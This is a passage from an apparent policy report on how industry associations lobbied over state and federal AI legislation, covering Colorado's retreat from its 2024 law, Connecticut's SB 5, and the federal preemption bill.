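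In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for AI developers on audits, incident reports and transparency about risks. In November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would not preempt stronger state laws. CCIA had estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

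CCIA also lost in Connecticut, where it opposed SB 5 at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it. Lamont signed the bill, but it was already much less demanding than the general laws the industry had fought elsewhere, and years of opposition may have helped to narrow it.

### Why did Colorado retreat?

Colorado's retreat from its 2024 law has at least five possible explanations. The order of events rules out some of them for particular steps in the retreat.

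| Explanation | What it helps to explain | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Associations' lobbying | The collapse of the August 2025 deal; lighter duties and divided liability in 2026 | Why the 2024 law passed |
| A reluctant governor | Why legislators reopened the law in a special session; the working group that followed | Why the August deal failed in the Senate |
| Public bodies' costs | The delay; special arrangements for schools | The end of developers' duty to prevent discrimination |
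| xAI's lawsuit | Possibly the pressure to finish a replacement in May 2026 | The delay, or the months of negotiation before the suit |
| Federal pressure | Possibly support for the 2026 replacement | The special session, which came before the executive order |

In July 2025, the White House had already raised the idea of withholding money from states with restrictive AI laws, so federal pressure could have influenced the delay. But Polis had reservations when he signed the law in May 2024, while Joe Biden was still president.

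Governor Polis's influence is harder to separate from that of the lobbyists. The CHRO Association's *AI in the Workplace*, a guide for employers, says that Polis pushed legislators to reopen the law after pressure from industry. It calls business lobbying against AI regulation "very successful". The association represents human resources executives and tells them to join lobbying coalitions, so it has an interest in saying that lobbying works. Polis may have listened to the industry because he already agreed with it.

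Connecticut, a rough comparison, also settled for disclosure without risk assessments, though no company had sued over an earlier law there. A lawsuit therefore wasn't necessary for a lighter law, although the one in Colorado may have hurried legislators. The Colorado evidence suggests that Polis's doubts kept the law open to change, and that associations, employers and public bodies then affected what replaced it. The record doesn't show how much of the final text came from any one of them.

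### Expertise and crowding out

Associations often say they help legislators write laws that work and that courts will uphold, and some evidence supports this claim. They were right that a developer of a general-purpose model may not know that an employer is using it to rank applicants, and courts have blocked several of the social media laws they called unconstitutional. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former environmental regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

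Associations can still use their expertise selectively. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than anyone else involved. A legislator who spends a hearing on the definition of "developer" has less time to ask who should pay when a hiring tool discriminates. If a bill's sponsor fixes the problem an association identified and the association then raises another objection, the drafting was probably not its main concern.

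Critics also say that associations crowd out everyone else. De Figueiredo and Richter (2013), in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, summarise research from 2004 which found that corporations and trade associations accounted for more than 84 percent of interest groups' lobbying spending at the federal level and 86 percent in the states, while groups organised around an issue or ideology accounted for 2 and 7 percent. Rossi and Stack (2023) write in *Representative Rulemaking* that regulated parties often dominate participation that engages with the substance of a proposal. Holm and Goodwin (2025) write in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* that individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while organised groups send very long ones that seem designed for later lawsuits.

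The groups that spend the most don't always win. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that policy historians often credit major changes to advocacy groups, even though business groups are far more numerous. That fits the AI record, in which unions and consumer groups won some provisions against much larger opponents. But historians study policies that changed, so they would mostly miss the bills that associations kept off the agenda.

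Giving legislators more experts of their own is a better remedy than excluding associations, which would also exclude what associations know. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society. In the veterans experiment, legislators responded to information from a staffer but not to the same information from a lobbyist. A legislature whose staff understood AI could check for itself claims like the one CCIA made to New York, that a chatbot bill covers language apps.
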